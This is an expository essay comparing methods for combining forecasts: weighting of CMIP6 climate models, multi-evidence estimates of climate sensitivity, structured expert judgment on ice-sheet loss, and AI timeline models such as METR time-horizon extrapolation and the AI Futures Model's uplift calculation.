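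A rule that penalises similarity could also penalise accuracy, since accurate models should come to resemble each other. Early versions of the method made this problem worse by using the same measures for performance and independence. Later versions use different measures for each, but some risk remains because two unrelated models that both reproduced the average climate perfectly would still look like copies.

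The final CMIP6 weights gave the best model about four times an equal share, and the worst three less than one twentieth of an equal share each. Every model with a TCR above 2.5°C got less than an equal share. The table shows how the weighting affects TCR and projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100.

| Quantity | Unweighted mean | Weighted mean | Weighted 66% range | Change in width of range |
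|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming, very high emissions | 4.1°C | 3.7°C | 3.1 to 4.6°C | −13% |
| Warming, low emissions | 1.1°C | 1.0°C | 0.7 to 1.4°C | −24% |
| TCR | 2.0°C | 1.9°C | 1.6 to 2.2°C | −38% |

The choice of emissions scenario still affects projections far more than the weights do. Other weighting methods can also shift projections in the opposite direction. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) weights models by how probable they make the observed temperatures. This method also gives less weight to models that are too warm over the historical period, but its projections are higher than the unweighted CMIP6 average and sensitive to the input assumptions.

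### Letting one model play the truth

Epidemic forecasters could test their weights against the following weeks' outcomes, and even then equal weights were hard to beat. Climate scientists test theirs against simulated outcomes. They remove one model from the ensemble, treat its simulation of the past as the observations, and use these to weight the remaining models. They then score the weighted projection against the removed model's simulation of the future. Repeating this for each model shows how often weighting helps.

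Brunner and colleagues used such a test to set σD. They chose the strongest weighting for which at least 80% of the models treated as the truth still fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the weighted projection. This coverage check prevents the weights from making the projection too narrow, at least when a model stands in for the real climate.

A separate test used each of 27 older CMIP5 models in turn as the truth and excluded that model's direct relatives from CMIP6. Weighting improved a proper score by 12% to 22% in the median case, depending on the period and scenario. It made the score worse in about 15% of cases, by up to about 25%. The worst case used MIROC-ESM as the truth. Its simulated past led the method to give more weight to models with less warming, but MIROC-ESM then warmed more than the unweighted average.

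Tests of this kind can also help scientists choose what to measure. *What aspect of model performance is the most relevant* treated runs from three climate models as the true summer temperatures in China. Weighting models by their past regional temperature trend generally gave better projections than weighting them by other measures.

These tests, like the simulated Ebola outbreaks, cannot reveal a mechanism that all the models lack. Some of the largest gains came when the model treated as the truth was far from the rest of the ensemble. Brunner and colleagues warn against designing weights around such cases because they expect the real climate to lie closer to the average.

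### The models that warmed too fast

In earlier phases of CMIP, most models had a climate sensitivity between 2°C and 4.5°C. ClimateForesight reports that 10 of 55 CMIP6 models exceeded 5°C, which other evidence made very unlikely. Several of these "hot" models also simulated too much warming in recent decades. Earlier IPCC reports had weighted every model equally, a practice known as "model democracy". Under that practice, the hot models would have raised the projections in the Sixth Assessment Report.

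The IPCC therefore stopped using the plain average for global temperature. It gave less weight to models that had overestimated past warming and combined these constrained projections with a simple climate model calibrated to a sensitivity range based on other evidence. For the effects of warming, it kept all the models but sorted their results by temperature instead of date. A hot model might reach 4°C of warming decades before the others, but it can still show what floods or heatwaves would look like at that temperature.

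This worked because many effects depend mainly on how much the planet has warmed and much less on when. The approach does not help a city that needs to know what to expect by 2050. For such uses, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and colleagues proposed keeping only models whose TCR lies between 1.4°C and 2.2°C, the IPCC's likely range. Many researchers had kept averaging all the CMIP6 models, partly because the IPCC's method was complicated to repeat.

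*How to judge a model beauty contest?* accepts the screening as a stopgap but objects to it as a lasting rule. Once scientists select models by TCR, the models no longer predict global warming and only add regional detail to an estimate from elsewhere. A rule based on one number also gives modellers a reason to adjust their models until they pass. Climate models have many adjustable settings, and errors that cancel out in today's climate may not cancel out in a warmer one. The rule could therefore favour a model whose errors were tuned to cancel over one with more realistic clouds. The essay suggests requiring models to meet minimum standards on several measures, which would reduce the incentive to tune for any single one.

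AI climate models show that a good fit to the past can be misleading. *Introducing AIMIP* (Henn, 2026) compares eight simulations by AI models trained on weather data from 1979 to 2014. They typically reproduced average climate patterns better than a conventional model, with errors up to half as large. But when the organisers suddenly warmed the ocean surface by 2°C or 4°C, the AI models' responses diverged widely, and some looked physically implausible. *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026) explains that these models learn correlations in past data and rely on them persisting. Conventional models calculate their response from physical laws, so they should generalise better, but their tuned approximations can cause a milder form of the same problem.

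### Better temperatures, less reliable rainfall

A climate model's simulation of past warming is relevant to its projection of future warming, but may indicate little about its projection of rainfall. In *To What Extent Does Discounting ‘Hot’ Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill*, McDonnell, Bauer and Proistosescu (2024) weighted models by how well they reproduced past global temperature and examined how this affected projections of other quantities.

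| Projection | Effect of weighting by past global temperature |
|---|---|
| Regional temperature | Smaller errors across most regions, though not all |
| Global rainfall | Better prediction, but possibly overconfident |
| Regional rainfall | Smaller errors in some regions and not in others |

The same team presented an earlier version of this work, *Evaluating Constraints on Future Climate Change Based on Model Skill* (2022), which found no improvement at all for rainfall. The later result is more favourable for the global average, but it still gives planners no reason to expect better rainfall projections for a particular region.

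Discarding hot models, which warm too fast, could also lead planners to underestimate regional risks such as drought. *Regional impacts poorly constrained by climate sensitivity* (Swaminathan, Schewe and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's projected changes in the conditions behind floods, droughts and wildfires generally do not correlate with its climate sensitivity. A hot model may therefore still be one of the better guides to regional drought.

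### Were the hot models wrong?

Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) challenge the case against the hot models. In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, they argue that natural variability held down warming in the decades that scientists used to judge the models. During a La Niña, for example, cool water spreads across the eastern Pacific and temporarily lowers global temperature, whatever the planet's sensitivity to carbon dioxide.

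The team estimated this natural effect and removed it from the observed trends. It then added satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the atmosphere between 2001 and 2024. In models with a high TCR, absorbed sunlight and heat escaping to space both rise faster, and the observed trends are closer to those models. Gyuleva and colleagues put TCR between 1.9°C and 2.6°C, compared with the IPCC's 1.2°C to 2.4°C. They gave each model family equal weight, which hardly changed the results.

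According to *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026), the downward effect was strongest from 1981 to 2014. Brunner and colleagues had weighted their models on almost exactly this period, and half of their performance measure was based on the temperature trend. Reto Knutti, a climate scientist at ETH Zurich, is an author of both studies. The tests that treated one model's output as the truth could not have ruled out this problem, because they average over many artificial histories with both lucky and unlucky trends, while the real weights depend on the single history that occurred.

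The question remains open. In *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026) also used data up to 2024, including two record-breaking years, and estimated a TCR of 1.81°C, with a 90% range of 1.28°C to 2.33°C. This range overlaps with the new one, but its centre is much lower. Aris quotes the climate scientist Drew Shindell, who welcomes the filtering of natural variability but is not yet convinced that the radiation trends are a good test of models. Gyuleva and colleagues also assume that variability explains at least part of the mismatch in Pacific temperatures. If the mismatch comes entirely from an error that all the models share, the ensemble's relationships between past and future warming may not apply to the real climate.

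One unrepresentative period can make good models look bad and lead people to give them too little weight. The COVID-19 hubs could discover such a mistake within weeks and change the weights, but climate scientists needed about a decade of additional observations to see that they might have made one.

### CMIP7

The seventh phase of CMIP is now producing results. Dingley and colleagues expect more than 30 centres to contribute over five million gigabytes of data. A subset of the experiments, the "assessment fast track", will supply the IPCC's next report. The historical simulations now run to the end of 2021 instead of 2014, so scientists can judge the models on a longer record. CMIP also requires standardised documentation for every model, which should make shared components easier to trace.

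The seven new emissions scenarios cover a narrower range than before. Their designers dropped emissions as high as those behind Brunner and colleagues' 3.7°C projection because they now consider them implausible, given climate policy and cheaper renewable energy. Centres are also running more simulations that calculate carbon dioxide concentrations from emissions. This is closer to how governments set policy, but it means that differences in how models represent the carbon cycle also affect their results.

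Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026) dates the first scenario runs to spring 2026. EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026) describes a November seminar where scientists discussed results from models that were already in the archive or being added to it. CLIVAR, an international ocean and climate research programme, has scheduled a workshop for January 2027 to test how well the new models reproduce past trends and natural variability. Participants will have until March 15, 2027, to prepare papers for the IPCC's next assessment.

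## Climate sensitivity and ice-sheet loss

Reweighting climate models cannot correct an error they all share, so climate scientists also use evidence from outside the models. They have estimated equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, by multiplying the likelihoods from several kinds of evidence. They have also consulted expert panels on polar ice loss, where models differ on whether an important mechanism operates, and have published the most contested projections separately.

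### Three lines of evidence

In 1979 a committee led by Jule Charney put climate sensitivity between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, and the IPCC still gave that range in 2013. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) narrowed the range by combining three kinds of evidence. Process evidence concerns how clouds, water vapour, ice and other parts of the climate respond as the surface warms. Historical evidence comes from the warming of the industrial era. Evidence from past climates comes mainly from the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, and a warm period about three million years ago.

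The three kinds of evidence all bear on a single physical relationship:

climate sensitivity = energy trapped by a doubling of carbon dioxide ÷ extra energy lost to space per degree of warming

Doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide traps about 4.0 watts per square metre. The process evidence suggests that Earth loses about 1.3 extra watts per square metre for each degree of warming, which gives a sensitivity of about 3.1°C.

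For each possible sensitivity, Sherwood and colleagues estimated how probable the evidence would be if that value were correct. Statisticians call this probability the likelihood. They then multiplied:

probability of a sensitivity ∝ starting probability × process likelihood × historical likelihood × past-climate likelihood

In their example, one line of evidence shows that sensitivity is above 3°C and another shows that it is between 0°C and 4°C, so it must be between 3°C and 4°C. The two ranges look very different but are compatible. A linear pool would be a mistake here because it would keep some probability below 3°C, which the first line of evidence rules out. Linear pooling suits rival theories, of which at most one can be right, rather than lines of evidence, which can all be right at once.

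### Why multiplying narrows a range

Suppose two lines of evidence give bell curves for climate sensitivity, one centred on 2.5°C and the other on 3.5°C, each with a standard deviation of 1°C. Before seeing the evidence, a forecaster considers all values equally likely.

| Method | Centre | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 4.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line A alone | 2.5°C | 1.00°C | 2.3% |
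| Line B alone | 3.5°C | 1.00°C | 15.9% |
| Linear pool | 3.0°C | 1.12°C | 9.1% |
| Multiplication, independent errors | 3.0°C | 0.71°C | 1.7% |
| Multiplication, half the error variance shared | 3.0°C | 0.87°C | 4.2% |

The linear pool gives a wider distribution than either line of evidence alone. Multiplying the two gives a narrower one, and makes a sensitivity above 4.5°C less likely than even line A does. If the two lines share half of their error variance and the forecaster overlooks this, they will report a 1.7% chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C when it should be 4.2%.

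Sherwood and colleagues compare combining evidence to measuring water temperature with a thermometer whose typical error is 2°C. Adding a reading from a different kind of instrument, equally accurate, reduces the error to 1.4°C. A second reading from the same thermometer adds nothing, because it will be wrong by the same amount. If the second reading comes from another thermometer by the same manufacturer, how much it helps depends on why these thermometers go wrong. The same problem would arise with two AI timeline estimates that both extrapolate METR's time horizons.

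Multiplication is also vulnerable to a single overconfident line of evidence. If one of two lines wrongly assigns the true value zero probability, multiplying them also gives it zero, whereas an equally weighted linear pool gives it half the probability the other line did.

### Looking for shared errors

Sherwood and colleagues therefore looked for mistakes that could affect more than one line of evidence, and asked whether each would push the estimates in the same direction. Some would partly cancel. For example, if scientists have overestimated how strongly air pollution cools the planet today, they will have overestimated sensitivity from the historical record. But the ice-age atmosphere was much dustier, and overestimating how strongly that dust cooled the planet would lead them to underestimate sensitivity from that period.

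They found one important error that would not cancel, involving the pattern of warming in the tropical oceans, which climate models have failed to reproduce. If this pattern is a response to carbon dioxide rather than a temporary fluctuation, both the process evidence and the historical evidence overestimate sensitivity. With only those two lines of evidence, the 90% range was 2.2°C to 6.9°C if their errors were independent and 2.1°C to 7.4°C if they shared this one. The difference was small because most of the uncertainty in each line came from other sources.

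They could not check for shared errors that nobody had thought of, so they also removed whole lines of evidence to see how much the answer changed.

| Calculation | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| All evidence | 2.6 to 3.9°C | 2.3 to 4.7°C |
| Without process evidence | 2.4 to 4.1°C | 2.0 to 5.2°C |
| Without the historical record | 2.3 to 3.7°C | 2.0 to 4.6°C |
| Without any past climates | 2.6 to 4.6°C | 2.2 to 6.4°C |
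| All evidence, different starting probabilities | 2.8 to 4.5°C | 2.4 to 5.7°C |

The lower end of the climate sensitivity range hardly changes, because every line of evidence makes a sensitivity below 2°C unlikely. The upper end depends much more on evidence from past climates, especially how much the planet cooled during the last ice age. That evidence is also the strongest argument against the "hot" CMIP6 models.

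The last row shows the effect of the starting probabilities. In the main calculation, Sherwood and colleagues treated all strengths of each climate feedback as equally likely beforehand. This makes high sensitivities improbable from the start, because sensitivity is the heat trapped by doubled CO2 divided by the energy lost per degree of warming. If the energy lost per degree falls from 2.0 to 1.8 watts per square meter, sensitivity rises only from 2.0°C to 2.2°C, but a fall from 1.0 to 0.8 raises it from 4°C to 5°C. When they instead treated all sensitivities up to 20°C as equally likely, the top of the 90% range rose by 1°C.

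"An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence" (2020) concluded that the 66% range would stay between 2.3°C and 4.5°C under any plausible assumptions. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C. The IPCC had high confidence in the 2°C bound but only medium confidence in the 5°C bound.

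Two teams can multiply likelihoods correctly and still disagree, because people have to judge how wide each likelihood should be. Marvel and Webb (2025), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, consider such judgments unavoidable and propose a way to combine those of several experts. Nic Lewis's estimates of climate sensitivity are lower than many experts find plausible. In the post *Climate Sensitivity*, Ken Rice (2025) praises Lewis's work but argues that an analyst should not only justify every assumption but also ask why the result differs from everyone else's.

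### The case for a higher sensitivity

The best-known recent dissent comes from the climate scientist James Hansen. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Hansen and Kharecha (2025) are more than 99% confident that sensitivity is substantially higher than 3°C. They argue that the IPCC relies too heavily on global climate models and has underestimated how much aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, cool the climate.

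A simplified calculation shows why aerosols matter. Suppose greenhouse gases trap 3 watts per square metre, aerosols reflect 1 watt, and the planet has warmed by 1.2°C. The net 2 watts produced 1.2°C, so the 4 watts from a doubling of carbon dioxide would produce 2.4°C. If aerosols reflect 1.5 watts, only 1.5 watts produced the same warming, and sensitivity is 3.2°C. (The calculation ignores the heat still entering the ocean, which would raise both figures.)

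Global temperature jumped by more than 0.4°C during 2023 and 2024. *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (2025) attributes about half of the jump to El Niño and most of the rest to a 2020 rule that cut pollution from ships. Hansen's team sees this as support for strong aerosol cooling.

The team's estimate of sensitivity also draws on past climates. *Climate Sensitivity*, a blog post by justdean, compares two recent estimates based on the ice-age record. Hansen and colleagues obtained 4.8°C, plus or minus 1.2°C, in 2023. In 2024, Cooper and colleagues accounted for how the geographic pattern of warming affects the planet's energy loss, and obtained a range of 2.1°C to 4.1°C. The two ranges overlap only between 3.6°C and 4.1°C. Hansen and Kharecha have other evidence, including satellite measurements of clouds, but if one correction can change an estimate this much, 99% confidence seems too high.

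Much of the public reply addressed whether warming has sped up, rather than how sensitive the climate is. In Salon's *A recent report finds climate change is accelerating faster than predicted* (2025), the climate scientist Michael Mann cites a 2024 study that found no acceleration. He and Ken Caldeira also point to Zeke Hausfather's analysis showing that recent temperatures are consistent with existing models. The 2024 study's title says only that a surge "is not detectable yet", and Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf detected one in 2026, according to AGU's *In a first, researchers confirm global warming has accelerated in last decade*. Their finding supports Hansen on acceleration but does not settle the sensitivity argument, because cleaner air would temporarily speed up warming whether sensitivity is 3°C or 5°C.

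### A disputed mechanism in Antarctica

Much of Antarctica's ice flows into floating shelves at the coast. If a shelf breaks up, it can leave a tall ice cliff. According to the marine ice-cliff instability hypothesis, a cliff above a certain height collapses under its own weight and exposes a taller one, so the retreat sustains itself.

Projections differ greatly depending on whether they include ice-cliff collapse. *Assessing the Impact of Retreat Mechanisms* (2017) used a model without it and projected that Antarctica would raise sea level by a median of 7 cm by 2100, with a 90% range from −1 cm to 29 cm. Three earlier projections had medians between 2 cm and 12 cm. In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard published a model that included it. Their mean projection was 64 cm or 105 cm, depending on the sea level they assumed for the warm period three million years ago.

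The average of 7 cm and 105 cm is 56 cm, which is unlikely under either model. Multiplying the models' probabilities does not help either, because the models represent two different theories of how ice behaves, and scientists have few observations they could use to choose between them. Researchers therefore asked glaciologists for their own probabilities.

### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

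The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method for combining experts' judgments that gives more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well. Colonna and colleagues used it to combine COVID-19 models. In Cooke's method, experts answer the questions of interest and also calibration questions from their own field. The analyst knows or will soon learn the answers to the calibration questions, which the experts don't know. For each question, the experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile.

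These percentiles divide the possible answers into four ranges. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, measures the departure from this pattern as

departure = 2 × sum over the ranges of [actual count × ln(actual count ÷ expected count)]

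The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would depart from the pattern at least this much by chance, so a score near 1 is good. The table shows the formula applied to three invented experts who each answer 16 questions.

| Expert | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0.8 | |
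| A | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0.99 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0.40 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.001 |

An information score then rewards experts for narrow distributions, measured against an even spread over a range wide enough to include everyone's answers. The weight is

weight ∝ calibration score × information score

and experts whose calibration falls below a chosen cutoff get no weight. The analyst uses the weights in a linear pool.

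If the three experts are equally informative, A gets 71% of the weight, B gets 29% and C gets less than 0.1%. C cannot make up for poor calibration by giving narrower ranges, because doubling the information score would only double a tiny weight. However, A and B differ by only two answers outside their 90% ranges, which could easily be luck. Cooke accepts that ten questions are enough to detect only large differences between experts, but finds that such differences are common.

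Cooke does not weight experts by proper scores on individual questions because these may not reflect an error that is obvious across the whole set. Suppose a forecaster gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses. The total Brier score is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although 100 heads would show that the forecaster was badly wrong about the coin.

### The 2019 ice-sheet panel

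*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to sea level. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) describes the expert panel. Twenty-two glaciologists each attended one of two workshops in 2018, in the United States or Britain, and answered 16 calibration questions. They then estimated snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica.

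The glaciologists estimated ice-sheet loss for two temperature paths, one levelling off at 2°C above pre-industrial levels and the other at 5°C. The organisers specified temperatures instead of emissions so that the glaciologists' views on climate sensitivity would not affect their estimates.

For the 5°C path, the weighted panel's median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 was 51 cm, with a 95th percentile of 178 cm. Adding mountain glaciers and the expansion of warming seawater raised the 95th percentile for the total rise above 2 metres. For 2200, the 95th percentile for the ice sheets alone was 7.5 metres.

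The panel also estimated how likely extreme losses were to occur together. For example, the organisers asked how likely extreme melting in Greenland would be if the flow of ice into the sea was already extreme. If three processes each have a 5% chance of an extreme loss, all three will be extreme once in 8,000 cases if they are independent, but once in 20 if they always occur together. Including the links between processes raised the panel's estimates by about 15%.

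The panel's high estimates do not make every high projection credible. Robert Kopp, one of the panel's organisers, called Hansen's sea-level projections "just flat wrong" in a post quoted in Inside Climate News' *New Research Led by James Hansen Documents Global Warming Acceleration*. He objected that they assume polar ice loss is already growing exponentially, which current measurements do not support.

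### Does the weighting work on new questions?

For the ice-sheet panel, Cooke reports a calibration score of 0.94 with performance weights and 0.13 with equal weights. The weighted result was also more informative, but the analysts had used the same 16 questions to choose the weights, so the comparison favours performance weights. Cooke's comparison across 58 studies, in which performance weights had the better combined score in 53, favours them for the same reason.

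A fairer test is to set the weights using some of the calibration questions and score the result on the others. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen did this with a set of earlier studies, leaving out one question at a time, and found no clear advantage for performance weights. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against performance weights. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight on the very question being scored. Later tests held back larger groups of questions, and Cooke reports that performance weights won by far more than chance could explain.

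Cooke also shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times to test whether the differences between experts were only luck. If they were, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In general they did not, but Cooke estimates that luck could still fully explain the differences in a fifth to a quarter of the studies.

All these tests score answers to calibration questions, but panels are meant to answer questions that nobody can yet check. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, point out that Cooke's method assumes experts who do well on the calibration questions will also do well on the others. They recommend asking both kinds of question in the same format, because skill at one task may not carry over to another. They also note that equal weights often do as well as performance-based weights for central estimates, and that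 some researchers in the field reject Cooke's method altogether. For the ice sheets, nobody has tested whether skill on questions with answers available around 2018 carries over to predicting the behaviour of ice in 2100.

The shape of the distribution matters too, since three percentiles leave most of it unspecified. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments* fitted several shapes to the same expert ranges for Antarctica and found that the choice of shape strongly affected the projections, above all for the extreme rises in sea level that the planners most needed to know about.

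### Projections with low confidence

The Sixth Assessment Report kept the contested ice processes separate from its main sea-level projections. For very high emissions, its main projection was a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, based on processes that scientists could model with at least medium confidence. A low-confidence projection drew on the 2019 expert panel and a model with ice-cliff collapse. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* gives that projection's 83rd percentile as 1.61 metres, including 0.56 metres from Antarctica.

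The IPCC kept the two projections separate because of what it called deep uncertainty about ice-sheet processes. Very few models had simulated ice-cliff collapse, and scientists disagreed about whether it would happen. Combining the projections would have required a probability for the collapse, and the IPCC had no agreed basis for choosing one. Leaving out the contested processes would have hidden the risk. After the expert panel, Willy Aspinall, another of its organisers, warned in a University of Bristol announcement that planners who look only at the "likely" range will probably misjudge the risks.

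A probability box, or p-box, can express this kind of doubt. Suppose the chance that the sea will rise by more than 1 metre is 5% if ice cliffs are stable and 60% if they are not. Someone who gives instability a 10% chance should put the overall chance at 10.5%, and someone who gives it a 50% chance should put it at 32.5%. The p-box puts the chance between 5% and 60%, and gives every other height its own pair of bounds. The IPCC built its low-confidence range this way, from the outer edges of the distributions that different methods produced.

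A single distribution would give one chance for each height, even if that number depended almost entirely on a guess about ice cliffs. The p-box avoids the guess by giving only a range, here 5% to 60%, without weighting the values within it. Treating those values as equally likely would produce a single distribution again, with an average of 32.5%.

The bounds are enough for some decisions. A port that would raise its sea wall if the chance of a 1-metre rise were above 3% can go ahead, because even the lower bound is above 3%. If its threshold were 20%, the decision would depend on whether ice cliffs are unstable, and the port might build a wall it can raise later. But a p-box cannot give an average cost, and its bounds are no more reliable than the methods behind them. If every method omits a mechanism, the true chance can lie outside the box.

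Newer research has weakened the case for rapid ice-cliff collapse. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues tested the mechanism in three ice-sheet models, using a cliff-failure rule based on more detailed physics than DeConto and Pollard's. They removed the floating ice in front of Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica, and the glacier did not retreat further this century in any of the models. When they forced it back into deeper water to expose a taller cliff, the ice sped up and thinned, which lowered the cliff and slowed its collapse.

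Agreement between three models is stronger evidence than a result from one, but all three used the same rule for cliff failure, so an error in that rule would affect them all. The simulations covered only one part of West Antarctica and do not rule out collapse elsewhere or after 2100. Thwaites could still lose a great deal of ice in other ways, such as melting from below by warm seawater.

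## AI timeline models

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability, like projections of ice-sheet loss, depend heavily on one disputed mechanism. AI systems that can do AI research may speed up the development of better systems, which would speed it up further. Forecasters disagree about how strong this feedback is, and until recently it was too weak to measure.

### Extrapolating a measured ability

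The simplest models extrapolate a measurable trend until it reaches a target. A common choice is METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system completes half the time. Suppose the horizon is 2 hours and a forecaster thinks automating software engineering requires a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon must then grow about 1,000-fold, which takes ten doublings.

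The answer depends on which years the forecaster uses to measure the trend. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. Ten doublings take 3.7 years at the fastest of these rates and 5.7 at the slowest. The target matters less, since tripling it from one working year to three adds only 1.6 doublings, or seven months at the fastest rate.

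The shape of the growth curve can matter as much as its speed. If the first doubling takes 135 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the first ten doublings take 2.4 years. All the remaining doublings fit into another 1.3 years, by the end of which the horizon becomes infinite. Forecasters call this superexponential growth. An infinite horizon would describe a system that could do any software task a human can, however long.

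### Compute and automated research

Other models start from the inputs to AI. They multiply the computing power used in training by the software's efficiency to get "effective compute", then estimate how much of it a milestone requires and when a company will have that much.

The best-known early example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which estimated the computation required by comparison with nature. The low end was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, and the high end was the computation of all nervous systems over the course of evolution, which is many trillions of times greater. Cotra gave six such hypotheses different weights and combined them, much as a linear pool combines rival theories. The resulting median date for AI that transforms the economy was about 2050, which Cotra moved to about 2040 two years later.

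Newer models add the feedback from automated research. In a toy version, one step is the progress that human researchers would make in a year at today's pace. The feedback depends on how much each step improves the AI systems that help with research, and on how much more work the next step needs because the easier ideas have been used up.

| Effect of each step on research speed | Effect on the work needed for the next step | Time for five steps |
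|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.0 years |
| 20% faster | 30% more | 5.9 years |
| 60% faster | 30% more | 3.4 years |

Progress accelerates only if AI raises research speed faster than the problems get harder. Data from before AI contributed much to research can't show which of the last two rows is closer to the truth, because AI's feedback on research speed was still weak.

### Reference classes

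A forecaster who trusts none of these mechanisms can ask how often long-running efforts succeed after many years without success. AI research began as a field in 1956, about 70 years ago. If every yearly chance of success seemed equally likely at the start, then after n years of failure

chance of success in the next m years = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

which gives 12% for the next ten years. Tom Davidson's 2021 report on "semi-informative priors" points out that this rule would have given the field a 50% chance of success in its first year. If the forecaster starts from a first-year chance of 1 in 300 instead, the figure for the next ten years falls to 2.6%. Davidson also tried counting growth in computing power or research effort instead of years, which raises the chance when those grow quickly. The method is a reasonable starting point, but it ignores almost everything people know about current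 AI systems.

In 2023 the research group Epoch AI made an early attempt to combine such different approaches. It collected published models and expert judgments, and its staff weighted each one by how much they trusted it. The result was a kind of multi-model ensemble, but the forecasts did not all define transformative AI in the same way, and some drew on Cotra's framework. Epoch AI also had no outcomes to test the weights against.

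### One model with three anchors

The AI Futures Model combines measured trends with feedback from automated research. It tracks AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one score. The AI Futures Project put the leading score at 161 in August 2026, rising by 15 points a year. In the model, more training compute and better software both raise the score, and AI that automates coding and research makes software improve faster. That month, the project added a delay to the model, so that a company benefits from better software only after training a new system with it. This made very fast acceleration less likely.

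The model still needs a threshold for how capable an AI must be to count as an automated coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) set this threshold in three ways in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

| Anchor | Trend used | How the model finds the finishing line | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | METR's measurements | The author guesses the horizon an automated coder would need | No finite horizon may be enough |
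| Coding uplift | How much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies | It follows from today's uplift and its rate of growth | People may misjudge their own speedup |
| Revenue | Annual revenue of the leading AI developer | The author guesses the revenue a company would have on reaching the milestone | Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power serves customers |

The revenue anchor is the easiest to calculate by hand. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, or about tenfold a year. If a company would have 30 times today's revenue when it built an automated coder, getting there would take 18 months at the current rate. But the authors expect growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year, and at fivefold it would take 25 months.

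Each author chooses the parameters, runs the model with each anchor and combines the three results in a weighted mixture, which is a linear pool. They give coding uplift the most weight because its finishing line is clearer than the others' and its growth looks closer to exponential than that of the time horizon. They then adjust the result for whatever they think the model leaves out. The final August forecasts for the automated coder were:

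| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters use the same model, yet their medians differ by more than two years and their 90th percentiles by 40 years. Publishing the forecasts separately keeps that disagreement visible.

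### The uplift calculation

Lifland and colleagues also give a simpler uplift model that needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1x means that AI does not speed up coding at all, so the model tracks the extra speed, uplift minus one, and assumes that it doubles at a constant rate:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2x, a target of 20x and a doubling time of five months. The extra speed (the uplift minus 1) must therefore grow from 1 to 19. This takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which runs from August 2026 to May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

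| Inputs | Doublings | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 |
| Current uplift 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 |
| Current uplift 4x | 2.7 | 13 |
| Target uplift 32x | 5.0 | 25 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 |
| Doubling time 10 months | 4.2 | 42 |

The full model puts the target uplift at 32x in the median case, but the target hardly matters. The current uplift matters far more, and the evidence on it conflicts. A METR experiment found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR thinks this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated an average of 4x.

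The evidence for the doubling time is even weaker. Anthropic's surveys went from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the extra speed grew 12-fold and doubled about every two months. The authors lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the newer system was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. The surveys also differed, since the 1.25x is the median answer from a group selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x is a geometric mean. If employees had always overstated their extra speed by the same factor, the doubling time would still be right, but the starting point would be too high. Kokotajlo settled on five months partly in deference to two colleagues, including Lifland, who felt that growth was slower.

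### Whether the three methods are independent

Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three anchors, "independently", as he put it, and took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

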